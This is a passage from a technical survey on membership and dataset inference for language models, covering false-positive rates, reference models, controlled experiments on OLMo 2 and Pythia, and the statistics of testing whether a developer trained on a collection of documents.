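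The usual way of testing membership inference attacks concealed their false positives. CIFAR-100 has five training images for every test image, so a rule that flags every image as a training member has a precision of 83%. In one of Rezaei and Liu's experiments, an attack's precision was 87%, hardly any better. When they reversed the ratio, so that non-members outnumbered members five to one, the same attack's precision fell to 21%. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* later found that most earlier attacks performed poorly at false-positive rates of 0.1% or less.

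An attack with a low overall FPR can still have a much higher FPR on documents that closely resemble the disputed ones. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes a hypothetical trial in which an auditor uses an attack with a very low FPR to accuse a company of training on private images. The company then shows the judge similar images that it certainly did not use. If the attack flags those too, the auditor's case weakens considerably.

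Rezaei and Liu searched another public dataset for images that were of the same class as a training image and that the accused model represented internally in a similar way. For one classifier, LiRA's false-positive rate rose from 0.034% on ordinary non-members to about 1.1% on these neighbours. Another attack's false-positive rate rose more than 1,800-fold. Generated images and slightly altered real ones had similar effects, though the increases varied a lot.

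An auditor might object that the company chose its examples to make the test fail. Rezaei and Liu reply that forensic scientists already make this kind of comparison. A DNA expert calculates the chance of a coincidental match within the relevant population, because genetic variants are more common in some groups than in others. They also cite studies of firearm examiners, whose error rate was 0.02% when the gun that fired the bullet was always among the candidates and 1.5% when it might be missing.

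The comparison is fair when the dispute is about one particular image. An FPR of 1.1% would still give the auditor some evidence, but much less than an FPR of 0.034% would. The image classifiers were also badly overfitted. The one in the LiRA example correctly classified 97% of its training images but only 58% of new ones, so its results do not carry over directly to large language models.

The effect on news articles in language models was larger, however. The near-copies that Liu and colleagues studied raised the FPR from 1% to 99.7%, so a test's overall FPR depends on how common such copies are. If a share $\pi$ of the absent articles have a copy in the training data, then

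$$\text{FPR} = (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}_{\text{no copy}} + \pi\,\text{FPR}_{\text{copy}}.$$

At those rates, the overall FPR rises to about 10.9% if only one in ten absent articles has copies in the training data. This could easily happen in a test on the publisher's articles, since news agencies supply the same story to many outlets.

### The argument that membership inference cannot prove training

These are all faults in particular evaluations, and better matching might fix some of them. In *Position*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that no membership inference attack, present or future, can prove to a third party that a commercial model was trained on someone's ordinary data.

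They begin with what an FPR means. Suppose a developer has collected a dataset that includes a document $x$. It flips a coin, removes $x$ if the coin lands heads, and trains a model $f$ on what remains. Let $D_0$ be the dataset without $x$. The test computes a score $T(f,x)$ and accuses the developer if the score falls in some range $S$. Its FPR is the chance of an accusation when the developer has removed the document:

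$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D_0)}\left[T(f,x) \in S\right].$$

This formula holds the document fixed and varies the model, so measuring the probability requires training many models on $D_0$ and counting how often the test returns a positive result. An outsider doesn't know what else is in $D_0$ or exactly how the developer trains, and could not afford to repeat the training anyway.

Published evaluations usually keep the one existing model and count how often the test flags other documents that the model wasn't trained on. Zhang and colleagues show with an invented example that this rate can be completely different from the real false-positive rate (FPR) for a document $x$, which is how often the test would flag $x$ across models trained without it. Suppose that such models have a loss of 0 on $x$ half of the time and 1 the other half, by chance, while their loss on every other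 unseen document is always 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 has a real FPR of 50% for $x$, but its FPR measured on the other documents is zero.

Assuming that models treat similar documents similarly rules out this extreme example. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors (2026)* makes this assumption explicitly and calibrates a planted test record's score against the scores of similar records, chosen to be close to it but not too close. An outsider with only one model cannot check whether the assumption holds for the disputed record.

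Zhang and colleagues consider three ways researchers have tried to avoid retraining. The most common is to use documents written after the model's training data ended, as in WikiMIA. They object that these documents can be told apart from the training data without using the model, as blind baselines show. They also argue that better benchmarks would help researchers compare attacks, but not learn how an attack behaves on a commercial model whose training data nobody outside the company knows.

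A more careful approach compares documents from just before and just after the training data's supposed cutoff date. Meeus and colleagues tried this with OpenLLaMA, an open model whose training data is public. When they compared scientific papers from February and March 2023, the AUC of word counts was 0.53, down from 0.69 across a wider range of dates. But differences remained. Das and colleagues found that the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a label used in submissions to a computer vision conference.

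Zhang and colleagues accept that this method reduces the shift but think it helps very little in practice. It can only test documents published shortly before the cutoff by sources that publish often, which rules out an article from 2015. The stated cutoff may also be wrong, since OpenAI acknowledges that some of its training data can be more recent. And a developer may have trained a model with an April 2023 cutoff on a 2022 copy of a newspaper's site. Articles published just before the cutoff would then be non-members, and testing them would not reveal that the developer used older ones. Older texts are also generally easier to detect because they have had more time to spread across the web.

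Maini and colleagues suggest that writers keep unpublished drafts and compare the model's scores on those with its scores on the published text. Because the same person wrote both at about the same time, this avoids most differences in date and subject. But a published article is usually more polished than its drafts, and that alone might make it more predictable to a model.

Publication can also cause false positives, as Zhang and colleagues illustrate with *Harry Potter*. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list, so that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". (British statistics show that the two first names are about equally common, and so are the two surnames.) Suppose also that a developer removes every passage of the books from its training data but keeps Wikipedia. The model will still assign a higher probability to the real text than to a version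 about Leo Osborne, because Wikipedia has many pages about Harry Potter. A test that compares the two versions will wrongly indicate that the developer used the books.

Measuring the false-positive rate properly would require training a model on data from a world in which Rowling had chosen the other name and every review, fan page and news story about Harry Potter used it. The same problem affects evidence in lawsuits. Some authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but it could have learned to do so from their Wikipedia pages.

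Zhang and colleagues accept tests for random strings planted before publication, where anyone can calculate the FPR. They also accept tests based on watermarks or the reproduction of long passages. They object to tests on ordinary text whose owner added no random strings or watermarks before publishing it.

### What a cooperating developer could change

The argument applies to an outsider who does not know the training data and cannot retrain the model. Zhang and colleagues consider membership inference sound in laboratory studies, where researchers know the data and can train a model with and without a given document. A developer that wants to prove a claim could run a test under similar conditions inside an enclave.

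Access to the training data would settle most objections about dates. The developer's logs could show when it collected each source, so a test would no longer depend on an announced cutoff. The developer could also hold back a random sample. For the licensed corpus, the verifier might draw 20,000 of the two million articles at random and have the developer exclude them from training. As Das and colleagues note for similar splits, the held-back documents must go through the same filters as the rest. The two groups would then have no systematic differences in date, subject or formatting. The sample must be drawn before training, because a developer that picks it afterwards could choose articles that the model happens to predict badly, which would make the rest look more like members.

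A random sample shows how often the test flags unused articles from the corpus, but not how often it would flag one particular article across many possible models, so the objection about one unlucky document and one unusual model remains. This matters little if the verifier wants to know whether the developer used the corpus as a whole. If the dispute is about a single document, only retraining many times without it gives the rate that Zhang and colleagues ask for. Even if 300 such models produced no false alarms, the verifier could only be 95% confident that the FPR was below 1%. Few developers could retrain a frontier model that many times, so in practice the verifier would have to rely on fitted curves or smaller models.

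Retraining could solve the *Harry Potter* problem, but only with access to the real training data. If the developer trains a second model on everything except the books, that model also learns about Harry Potter from Wikipedia, and the comparison is fair. If the verifier builds its own reference models from other data, that data may lack the reviews and fan pages, and the test would then raise the same false alarm.

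Liu and colleagues say near-copies remain a flaw even with perfect access to retraining, but their experiments show that this depends on what the reference models were trained on. In their main test, the auditor could train as many reference models as it liked but could not see the real training data, so its models were trained without the copies. When they added the copies to the reference models' training data in an experiment with Wikipedia text, the test again identified the exact passage almost perfectly. It did less well on news articles, where the AUC was 0.98 for detecting copies but 0.75 for telling whether the exact article was present alongside them.

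Accounting for only some of the copies can leave the false-positive rate (FPR) far too high. For news stories with eight other versions in the training data, a test meant to have a 5% FPR had a rate of 70% when the reference models included one of those versions, 19% with two, and 6% with four. Ordinary deduplication did not help much either. Liu and colleagues removed articles that were at least 80% similar to another and retrained, but less similar versions remained, and the test wrongly flagged over 90% of the absent articles they resembled. A stricter threshold that allowed for copies lowered the FPR to 5%, but the test then detected none of the training articles without copies and only 17% of those with copies.

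The verifier also has to trust that the developer supplied the data it really used. If the developer rewords the biology papers and hides them among its other documents, the retrained models will learn from them too, and a comparison with the original model will not reveal that the papers were used. When an auditor cannot list all the plausible copies of a document, Liu and colleagues recommend giving no verdict on whether the exact file was used and leaving that question to signed records or an inspection of the training data.

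## What controlled experiments find in language models

When members and non-members really match, scores that use only the model under test do little better than guessing. A close reference model helps a lot, but even then a test rarely identifies a document that the developer trained on only once. Whole collections, documents with several copies, and some data from the last stages of training are easier to detect. All this evidence comes from open or purpose-built models with at most 32 billion parameters.

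### Without a reference model

Wang and colleagues used their split between documents before and after a checkpoint to test Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They took each model at step 97,000 of 143,000, when it had almost finished its first pass through the data. Six attacks, including plain loss, the zlib ratio, Min-K% and Min-K%++, had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly above 0.5 at any model size. The highest TPR at an FPR of 1% was 2.5%, from MoPe on the smallest model. MoPe, which makes small changes to the model's weights, had a TPR of 0.6% on the largest model.

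The experiment could have missed a weak trace. Its AUCs have a standard error of about 0.013, so only a value above roughly 0.525 would have been distinguishable from chance. Banaei and colleagues, with nearly five times as many documents in each group, measured an AUC of 0.519 for plain loss on another model. But a margin that small is no use to a verifier, because at an FPR of 1%, plain loss caught only 1.4% of the members, compared with 1% for random flagging.

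The scores looked somewhat better on larger models. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested the OLMo 2 models, which have 1 to 32 billion parameters. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) publishes the models and their training data, so the researchers could take non-members from the same sources as the members and discard any candidate that shared 20% or more of its 13-token runs with the training data. They then picked members with a similar vocabulary and, where possible, similar dates and quality. Word counts could not separate the two groups. The zlib ratio, one of the oldest scores, was the best of 15 attacks that need no labelled examples, with an average AUC of 0.68. Three attacks trained on labelled members and non-members did no better.

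Much of that success came from three sets of purpose-built mathematics problems, on which the better attacks had an average AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.59 on everything else. On academic papers the average was 0.50, no better than chance, which is discouraging for finding biology papers this way. Even 0.59 may overstate how well the attacks detect training data because, as Banaei and colleagues point out, the groups being compared match in quality, date and vocabulary but not in how hard they are to predict, and plain loss mostly measures that difficulty.

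Badly matched groups can also hide evidence of training. When Shi, Xiang and colleagues picked members at random instead of matching them, the AUC of plain loss on mathematical web pages rose by 0.29, while the AUC of the zlib ratio on the same pages fell by 0.31. A verifier therefore can't assume that a flawed comparison always overstates the evidence against the developer.

### With 128 reference models

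One explanation for these results is that the attacks are too weak. LiRA is much stronger, but it needs many reference models, and researchers had thought this would take too much computation for language models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) applied it to language models in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and used 128 of them as references for each target. In the main experiment, each model made a single pass through about 20 tokens of web text per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed amount of computation.

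LiRA clearly beat guessing but never reached an AUC of 0.7. The AUC was 0.699 for the model with 85 million parameters, 0.689 at 302 million, 0.547 at 489 million and 0.553 at 1 billion, with no steady trend. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%, so adding more would hardly have helped. Even LiRA's highest scores were unreliable. Hayes and colleagues tested it on a pool of documents, half of which were members of one model's training data. Of the 1,000 documents that LiRA scored as most likely to be members, 287 were non-members.

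LiRA's AUC rose further when training departed from normal practice. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass through its data, but 0.744 when it made two passes through half as much. A 140-million-parameter model trained on only about 524,000 documents had an AUC of 0.604 after one pass, 0.864 after two, 0.944 after three, and close to 1.0 after 13. LiRA can evidently detect training data when a model trains on it repeatedly, so its results elsewhere are probably modest because the data left only a faint trace in the model, not because the method is defective.

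An attack's average performance can also be stable while its verdicts on individual documents are arbitrary. Hayes and colleagues trained a 302-million-parameter model 127 times on the same half a million documents, changing only the random seed, and ran LiRA on every version. The AUC barely changed, with a mean of 0.752 and a standard deviation of 0.007. But at an FPR of 2%, the verdicts on 18.4% of the members were split so evenly across the 127 versions that a statistical test could not distinguish them from coin flips. This happened to almost no non-members, because the threshold was set on their scores. Even at a stricter FPR of 0.1%, about 15% of the correct flags were still indistinguishable from coin flips.

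A developer could fairly use this finding to dispute a flag on a single article, because the same code and data with another seed might have produced the opposite verdict. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) similarly found that LiRA's scores are still useful for ranking documents, but that the very top of the ranking is unstable. It also found that LiRA's precision drops substantially on models that perform well on new data when members are rare and the tester sets thresholds with shadow models.

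### A coin-flip experiment on OLMo 2 1B

Those models were small because each was trained from scratch. Banaei and colleagues instead repeated the last part of AI2's official training run for OLMo 2 1B. AI2 had first trained the model on about 4 trillion tokens, and then on another 50 billion in a stage called *mid-training*, which uses more carefully chosen text. During mid-training the learning rate, which sets how far each batch moves the weights, falls steadily to zero.

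The researchers assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly scientific papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The two documents in each pair came from the same kind of source, had similar lengths and were about equally hard for the model to predict before mid-training. The researchers flipped a coin to decide which document in each pair to train on and which to hold out. They then repeated mid-training with AI2's settings and data order, but replaced about 0.2% of the text with the chosen documents. The model AI2 had already released from the original run was mid-trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the replaced text, so this *twin* could serve as an almost ideal reference model.

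Before training, the researchers also searched AI2's earlier data for passages of 40 words or more that appeared in the candidates, and replaced 156 candidates that had such matches. Their main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the chosen document was new to the model and went into the training data once.

They calculated each document's gain, which is its average log-likelihood per token under the retrained model minus the same average under the twin. In each pair, they subtracted the held-out document's gain from the gain of its partner in the training data. They averaged these differences to estimate the effect of training on a document.

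The result was +0.0221 nats per token, so training on a document once raised the typical probability of each of its tokens by about 2.2%. The document in the training data gained more than its partner in 85.4% of the pairs, far too many to be chance. But the difference varied a lot from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of 0.0309, which is larger than the effect.

This variation makes individual documents hard to identify. Even with the twin as the reference, the log-likelihood ratio had an AUC of 0.767 and a TPR of only 3.8% at an FPR of 1%. Dividing each document's ratio by its standard error raised the TPR to 8.8%. If 0.2% of the tested documents were members, about the same as the share of text replaced here, only 0.8% of the documents flagged by the plain ratio would be members. In the biology example, where 1,000 of the 100,000 documents had entered the training data, the plain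 ratio would flag 38 of those 1,000 and 990 of the others.

Scores that did not use a reference model had AUCs between 0.517 and 0.566 on the same pairs. Min-K%++ did slightly better than Min-K% here but much worse on OLMo-Detect, so a verifier can't assume that any one of these scores will be the best everywhere.

Some kinds of text were much easier to detect than others. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each group of documents, the ratio detected 52.0% of the StackExchange posts but only 5.5% of the full-length arXiv papers. Training had raised the probability of both by about the same amount, but the increase varied much more among the arXiv papers. Combining separate thresholds with the standardised ratio detected 31.4% of all members and 12.5% of the arXiv papers. These figures are less certain than the overall ones because each threshold depends on the highest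 scores of a few non-members.

Testing more of each document helped only up to a point. For arXiv papers, the AUC was 0.587 when the test used the first 16 tokens and 0.726 when it used 4,096, and scoring the rest of the paper added almost nothing. The file format mattered more. When the training data contained text from a paper's LaTeX source but the test used text extracted from its PDF, the effect was only about 35% as large, though the estimate is rough. A publisher that supplies its articles in a different format from the one the developer used could therefore lose most of the evidence.

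### How good the reference has to be

The twin existed only because AI2 happened to have released a run with the same seed. Banaei and colleagues also tried two references that would be easier to get. One was AI2's run of the same stage with a different seed, which used the same data in a different order. The other was the published checkpoint from just before mid-training. The last column of the table shows how many matched pairs a test of the whole collection would need to detect its use 80% of the time, at a false positive rate of 5%.

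| Reference model | AUC for one document | TPR at 1% FPR | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin with the same seed | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |
| Run with a different seed | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| Checkpoint from before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |

Thirteen pairs were enough, or seven with the standardised ratio, because the variation between documents averages out when a test combines many of them. If the verifier has unused arXiv papers for comparison, a test can therefore show quite clearly that a developer trained on a set of papers, even when testing the same model on one paper reveals almost nothing.

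The order of the data hardly mattered, but the run with a different seed used exactly the same data as the twin. An outsider could not reproduce a commercial developer's data, so they could at best match these figures. A cooperating developer could do better by repeating the stage inside an enclave on its real data without the licensed articles. If those articles entered only during a late stage, the developer would not have to repeat the rest of the training. For OLMo 2 1B, mid-training accounted for only about 1.2% of all training tokens.

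### Documents that became more probable without being used

Documents that the coin flip had kept out of training also became more probable. Relative to the twin, held-out arXiv papers gained an average of 0.0421 nats per token. An arXiv paper used once in training gained only 0.0232 more than its held-out partner, so most of its increase did not come from training on that paper. Held-out Wikipedia pages gained 0.0107 and held-out StackExchange posts gained 0.0066.

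The most likely cause is that the model learned from related documents. About 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv papers, which probably made other scientific papers easier to predict. By comparison, two of AI2's own runs with different seeds differed by an average of only 0.0001 on unused documents. The amount of related text does not fully explain the result, because the smaller groups do not follow the same order. Banaei and colleagues also could not rule out that hardware differences contributed.

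This shift could easily make a truthful developer look dishonest. Suppose the developer excluded the restricted biology dataset but added thousands of other microbiology papers. The model would then assign the restricted papers a higher probability without having trained on them. A verifier who compared them with ordinary web pages would conclude that the developer had used them, and testing more papers would only make this false conclusion look more certain. When Banaei and colleagues compared sets of 13 arXiv papers with StackExchange posts, none of which had been used in training, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

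Comparison documents therefore have to come from the same field as the disputed ones. The held-back sample described earlier would meet this requirement for the licensed corpus. A government that restricts every paper on a subject may have no comparable papers left.

### Repetition and forgetting

Banaei and colleagues put some arXiv papers into the training data up to 32 times. The effect grew nearly in proportion to the number of copies, from +0.0232 nats per token for one copy to +0.1593 for eight and +0.7258 for 32. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test caught 6% of the papers with one copy, 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight. These rates are approximate, because there were only about 100 pairs at each level above one copy and the thresholds depended on one or two held-out papers. Even with eight copies, if only 0.2% of the papers tested were in the training data, only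 13% of the papers the test flagged would be.

Nik Khah found almost no benefit from copies in ordinary training data. The AUC of plain loss was 0.66 for sentences with fewer than ten copies, 0.59 for those with 10 to 99 and 0.57 for those with 100 to 999, differences within the margin of error. To avoid comparing different sentences, a second experiment measured the loss of each of 747 sentences from six novels in an OLMo 2 model and in a Pythia model of similar size. If copies leave a trace, the model whose training data contained more copies of a sentence should predict it better. Among sentences from the same novel, the rank correlation was −0.08 for models with about 7 billion parameters and −0.07 for those with about 13 billion, where −1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none.

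Several differences between the two studies probably explain the contrast. The arXiv papers were long, their exact copies all fell within the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining, and the twin was an excellent reference. Nik Khah's sentences had only 10 to 16 words, their copies were scattered across trillions of tokens, and the reference model came from another family, which made it a poor reference. The arXiv figures are the better guide to a dataset that a developer deliberately repeats late in training, while the results from the novels are more relevant to old text copied across the web.

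When a document appears in training also affects how much the model initially learns from it and how much it later forgets. Checkpoints saved during mid-training show that documents from the first part of the stage had a large effect at first, 0.0843 nats per token, because the learning rate was still high, but only 21% of it survived to the end. The last documents had a much smaller initial effect, 0.0217 nats per token, but 82% of it remained. These differences happened to cancel out, so documents inserted early were about as easy to detect in the finished model as those inserted late.

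In that experiment, about 19% of the original effect remained after another 12,000 to 16,000 updates, or roughly 25 to 34 billion tokens. Trillions of tokens would follow a document from the beginning of pretraining. The researchers could not afford to repeat that stage, so they did not measure how much of such a document's trace would survive. Hayes and colleagues likewise found that documents from late in training were generally easier to detect in their small models.

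### Later training stages

After mid-training, developers turn a model into a chatbot through *post-training*. AI2 first trains on example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally uses reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct solutions. Banaei and colleagues put both the retrained model and its twin through AI2's full post-training process, and 89% of the average effect remained.

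Individual documents, however, became harder to detect after post-training. The overall AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697, and the AUC for StackExchange posts fell from 0.962 to 0.745. The documents that stood out before post-training were often different from those that stood out afterwards. A verifier with access to checkpoints would do better to test the one from before post-training, though the final chatbot may still be good enough for testing a collection of documents.

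#### Fine-tuning data

Tests do better when the disputed data was used for *fine-tuning*, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. A window-based attack, which compares the target model with a reference model over short stretches of text instead of whole documents, had an average AUC of 0.826. The method of Ilić and colleagues, described earlier, requires no training, only one pass of the text through each of the two models.

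Fine-tuning data should leave a clearer trace than pretraining data because the dataset is smaller, the model may pass over it several times, and little later training follows to weaken the effect. The model before fine-tuning is also a close reference, and anyone can download it if it is open. In experiments by Hayes and colleagues, AUC rose steeply over repeated passes, which fits this explanation.

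But data from a large company's fine-tuning stage may be much harder to detect. On OLMo 2, the better attacks tested by Shi, Xiang and colleagues had average AUCs of only 0.59 and 0.62 on two sets of example conversations, and 0.50 on conversations used to teach the model which answers people prefer. These attacks did not compare the target with its earlier checkpoint. AI2's fine-tuning was also fairly large, using more than 860,000 examples and two passes for the 1B model. It therefore matters to the publisher whether the developer kept a checkpoint from just before it added the licensed articles.

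#### Reinforcement-learning data

Reinforcement learning is, in principle, a harder case for these tests. The model writes its own solutions to a problem and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. It does not train directly on the wording of the problem or on a published answer, so training is less likely to lower the loss on that text.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues also tested preference and reinforcement-learning data. Self-Critique, an attack that looks at a model's outputs rather than the probability of a given text, had an average AUC of 0.47 on these data, no better than guessing. The better attacks based on probabilities did much more well on the reinforcement-learning problems, with an average AUC of 0.90 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 0.74 on another set called MATH. However, AI2 had also used GSM8K problems during mid-training. The 0.90 could come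 entirely from that earlier stage, so it is not good evidence that reinforcement learning leaves a detectable trace.

### What follows for frontier models

The studies cover very different combinations of model size and training data:

| Study | Parameters | Training tokens | Reference used | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 70 million to 2.8 billion | about 200 billion at the tested checkpoint | none | AUC 0.49 to 0.51 |
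| Hayes and colleagues, main experiment | 10 million to 1 billion | 0.2 to 20 billion | 128 models | AUC 0.55 to 0.70 |
| Banaei and colleagues | 1 billion | 4 trillion, then 50 billion | same-seed twin | AUC 0.767 |
| Nik Khah, two-model comparison | about 7 and 13 billion | 4 to 5 trillion (OLMo 2); 0.3 trillion (Pythia) | model from another family | rank correlation −0.08 and −0.07 |
| Shi, Xiang and colleagues | 1 to 32 billion | about 4 to 6 trillion | none | best average AUC 0.68 |

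Most leading developers don't publish the size of their models or how much text they train on, so any extrapolation from this table is partly guesswork. At least three things would change at once.

Larger models probably make the verifier's test more effective, but not reliably. When Hayes and colleagues kept the training data fixed at about 8.3 million documents, they identified more members in larger models at every false positive rate they tested. When the data grew in step with the model, as it usually does in practice, the advantage disappeared. On OLMo 2, the average AUC of the better attacks that need no labelled examples rose from 0.61 at 1 billion parameters to 0.68 at 13 billion, but only by another 0.01 at 32 billion. Nik Khah saw no increase between 7 and 13 billion, though the larger models in that comparison ran at reduced numerical precision, which may have hidden a small increase.

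More training data probably makes detection harder, mainly because the model trains on more text after each document. Text it trained on before the document seems to matter less. OLMo 2 1B had trained on about 4,000 tokens per parameter before mid-training, about 200 times the ratio in the main experiment by Hayes and colleagues, and a single document added late in training still had a measurable effect. A bigger training set also contains more near-copies and more text on related subjects, both of which can make unused documents look as if they were in the training data.

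Repetition helps the verifier most, and licensed data is more likely to be repeated in training than data the developer promised to exclude. A developer that pays for two million news articles has a reason to use them more than once, or to save them for a late stage of training, when good text has the most value. Biology papers that got in through a web crawl would more likely appear once or twice at random points. The licensed corpus should therefore be considerably easier to detect in a frontier model than a partial breach of the promise to exclude the biology dataset.

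A test of a large collection can still work when the trace is much fainter. The number of pairs it needs grows with the inverse square of the effect, so if the trace were ten times weaker and the variation stayed the same, the test would need roughly 1,200 pairs instead of 13. A publisher with 20,000 held-back articles could easily supply that many. Individual articles, which were already hard to identify with the stronger trace, would be practically impossible to identify.

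None of these experiments inserted documents at random into the training data of a model with more than about 1 billion parameters, or followed a document from the start of a trillion-token pretraining run to the end. They also did not separate the trace of reinforcement learning from that of earlier training on the same problems. The largest model in the table has 32 billion parameters, and the attacks on it used no reference model. A frontier developer could fill part of the gap by randomly choosing one document from each of a few thousand pairs to include in its next mid-training run. The documents would take up a tiny share of the data, but producing a close reference model would require running that stage a second time without them.

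## Testing a whole collection at once

A verifier who suspects that a developer trained on a whole collection only needs to show that the model predicts the collection better, on average, than comparable text it was not trained on. The verifier does not have to identify any single document as training data.

### Why many weak scores add up

Suppose the verifier has $n$ pairs of documents. One document in each pair comes from the disputed collection, and the other is a comparable one that the developer certainly did not use. The verifier subtracts the second document's score from the first's. These differences should average zero if the developer did not use the collection, and some small positive amount $\Delta$ if it did.

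Individual differences vary widely, with a standard deviation of $s$. Their mean varies much less, because high and low values cancel out, and its standard error is $s/\sqrt{n}$. A one-sided test rejects the null hypothesis when the mean is more than $z_\alpha$ standard errors above zero, where $z_\alpha$ depends on the false-positive rate the verifier will accept. To clear that threshold with the desired power, the true average has to lie a further $z_\beta$ standard errors above it, so $\Delta = (z_\alpha + z_\beta)\,s/\sqrt{n}$. Writing $d$ for $\Delta/s$ and solving for $n$ gives

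$$n \approx \left(\frac{z_\alpha + z_\beta}{d}\right)^2.$$

$z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 5% false-positive rate, and $z_\beta$ is 0.842 for 80% power. In the coin-flip experiment on OLMo 2 1B, $d$ was about 0.71, so $n = ((1.645 + 0.842)/0.71)^2 \approx 12.3$, and the verifier needs 13 pairs. A $d$ of 0.3 would require 69 pairs, and a $d$ of 0.1 would require 619.

A stronger trace therefore greatly reduces the number of texts needed. In *LexiMark*, German, Antebi and colleagues (2025) needed about 40 texts to detect, with a p-value below 0.05, that a dataset had been used for fine-tuning or further pretraining. When they replaced some words with less predictable synonyms before training, six texts were enough. By the formula, that corresponds to an effect about 2.6 times as strong.

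The calculation assumes that the differences would average exactly zero if the developer had not used the collection. Suppose instead that the disputed documents are a tenth of a standard deviation easier to predict for some other reason. This bias stays the same as $n$ grows, while the standard error shrinks. A test with a nominal 5% false-positive rate would then have an actual rate of 26% with 100 pairs and 94% with 1,000.

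### Dataset inference step by step

The best-known test of a whole collection is called dataset inference. *Dataset Inference* (2021) introduced it for image classifiers, as a way for a company to show that someone had stolen its model or its private training data, and found that ten examples could be enough. Maini and colleagues later adapted it to language models. In the publisher's case, it would work as follows:

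1. The verifier takes a *suspect set* of 2,000 licensed articles and a *held-out set* of 2,000 articles from the random sample that the developer excluded from training.
2. It splits each set at random into two halves, A and B.
3. For every article in the A halves, it computes 52 scores. They include loss, the zlib ratio, Min-K%, comparisons with reference models, and comparisons with slightly altered copies of the text.
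4. It fits a linear regression to these scores, with the suspect articles labelled 0 and the held-out articles labelled 1. The regression gives each score a weight.
5. It applies the same weights to the articles in the B halves, which reduces each article to one number. A t-test then checks whether the average for the suspect articles is lower than the average for the held-out ones by more than chance would explain.

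The regression combines the scores because no single score works on every kind of text. Scores based on altered copies helped on pages from Common Crawl, a large public web archive, but not on another collection of web pages, where perplexity was more useful. The split into halves prevents a false result. With 52 scores, a regression can nearly always find some combination that separates the two sets it was fitted to, so only articles it was not fitted to can show whether the difference is real.

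Maini and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models, comparing training and validation texts from each of the Pile's 20 parts. With 1,000 texts, the p-value was below their threshold of 0.1 for every part, and often below $10^{-30}$. About 100 texts were enough to meet that threshold for more than half of the parts. Detection was easier with larger models and with models whose training data still contained duplicates.

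To look for false positives, they compared two halves of the validation data, neither of which Pythia had trained on. No comparison fell below 0.1. (The paper's introduction puts all these p-values above 0.5, but its detailed results only put them above 0.1.) This is less reassuring than it seems, partly because of how they combined the results of ten different random splits:

$$p_{\text{combined}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{10} (1 - p_i).$$

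Ten p-values of 0.1 combine to 0.65, and ten of 0.5 combine to 0.999. If all ten splits gave the same p-value, the combined value would fall below 0.1 only if that p-value was below about 0.0105, which happens about 1% of the time by chance. The formula makes false positives rare, but it also means a combined value near 1 is not strong evidence that the developer left the data out.

The two validation halves also matched by construction, so comparing them could not have revealed any difference between training and validation texts that was unrelated to training.

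### When the held-out set does not match

Even a very small difference between the two sets matters here. The blind baselines that Meeus and colleagues ran on the Pile had AUCs of up to 0.55, which is harmless in a test of single documents. But if a difference between the sets separated the scores in a pooled test by that much, a t-test on 1,000 texts from each group would wrongly reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level about 99% of the time. At an AUC of 0.52, it would do so about 48% of the time.

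Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, produced such an error using 1,400 posts by a single blogger. They shuffled the posts, fine-tuned a small Pythia model on 450 of them and ran dataset inference on posts they had left out. The test indicated that the model had trained on those left-out posts, with a p-value of 0.002 when they took five passages from each post and below 0.001 when they took more. A small classifier given only the text could barely separate the two groups, with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.59.

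Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the subjects of the posts. But the split was random, so neither group should have been systematically easier to predict. A likely cause is that the test counted passages from the same post as independent evidence, although they share a subject and vocabulary. Twenty-five passages from one gardening post provide little more evidence about the blogger's other posts than five do. A verifier can avoid this by keeping all of a document's passages in the same half and counting documents, not passages, when calculating the standard error.

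Official benchmark splits cause the same problem on a larger scale. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) ran three detection methods on 25 open models and compared the verdicts with what the developers had disclosed. Only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. Dataset inference got 28 of 32 verdicts right on texts from the Pile, with no false positives. But it missed the Common Crawl training data in all four Pythia models tested, perhaps because the study used only four scores, while Maini and colleagues had used 52.

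On OLMo 2, dataset inference correctly detected that the models had trained on GSM8K's training questions. It also flagged the training questions of two other benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, in all three model sizes, although AI2 had not trained the models on them. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the training and test questions of these benchmarks differ in difficulty or style. The method also failed to detect the training questions of the MedQA exam benchmark in any of seven medical models that had trained on them.

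The original version for image classifiers had a different flaw. It could flag an independently trained classifier as a stolen copy. In *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) divided the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 into two halves, trained a classifier on each, and tested whether the second was a stolen copy of the first. The test wrongly indicated that it was, with an average p-value of about $10^{-8}$ from only ten images and even lower values from more. This happened because two classifiers trained on the same kind of picture respond to new pictures in much the same way, even if neither was copied from the other. The 2021 experiments did not reveal this flaw because their innocent classifier was trained on the same public images used to calibrate the test.

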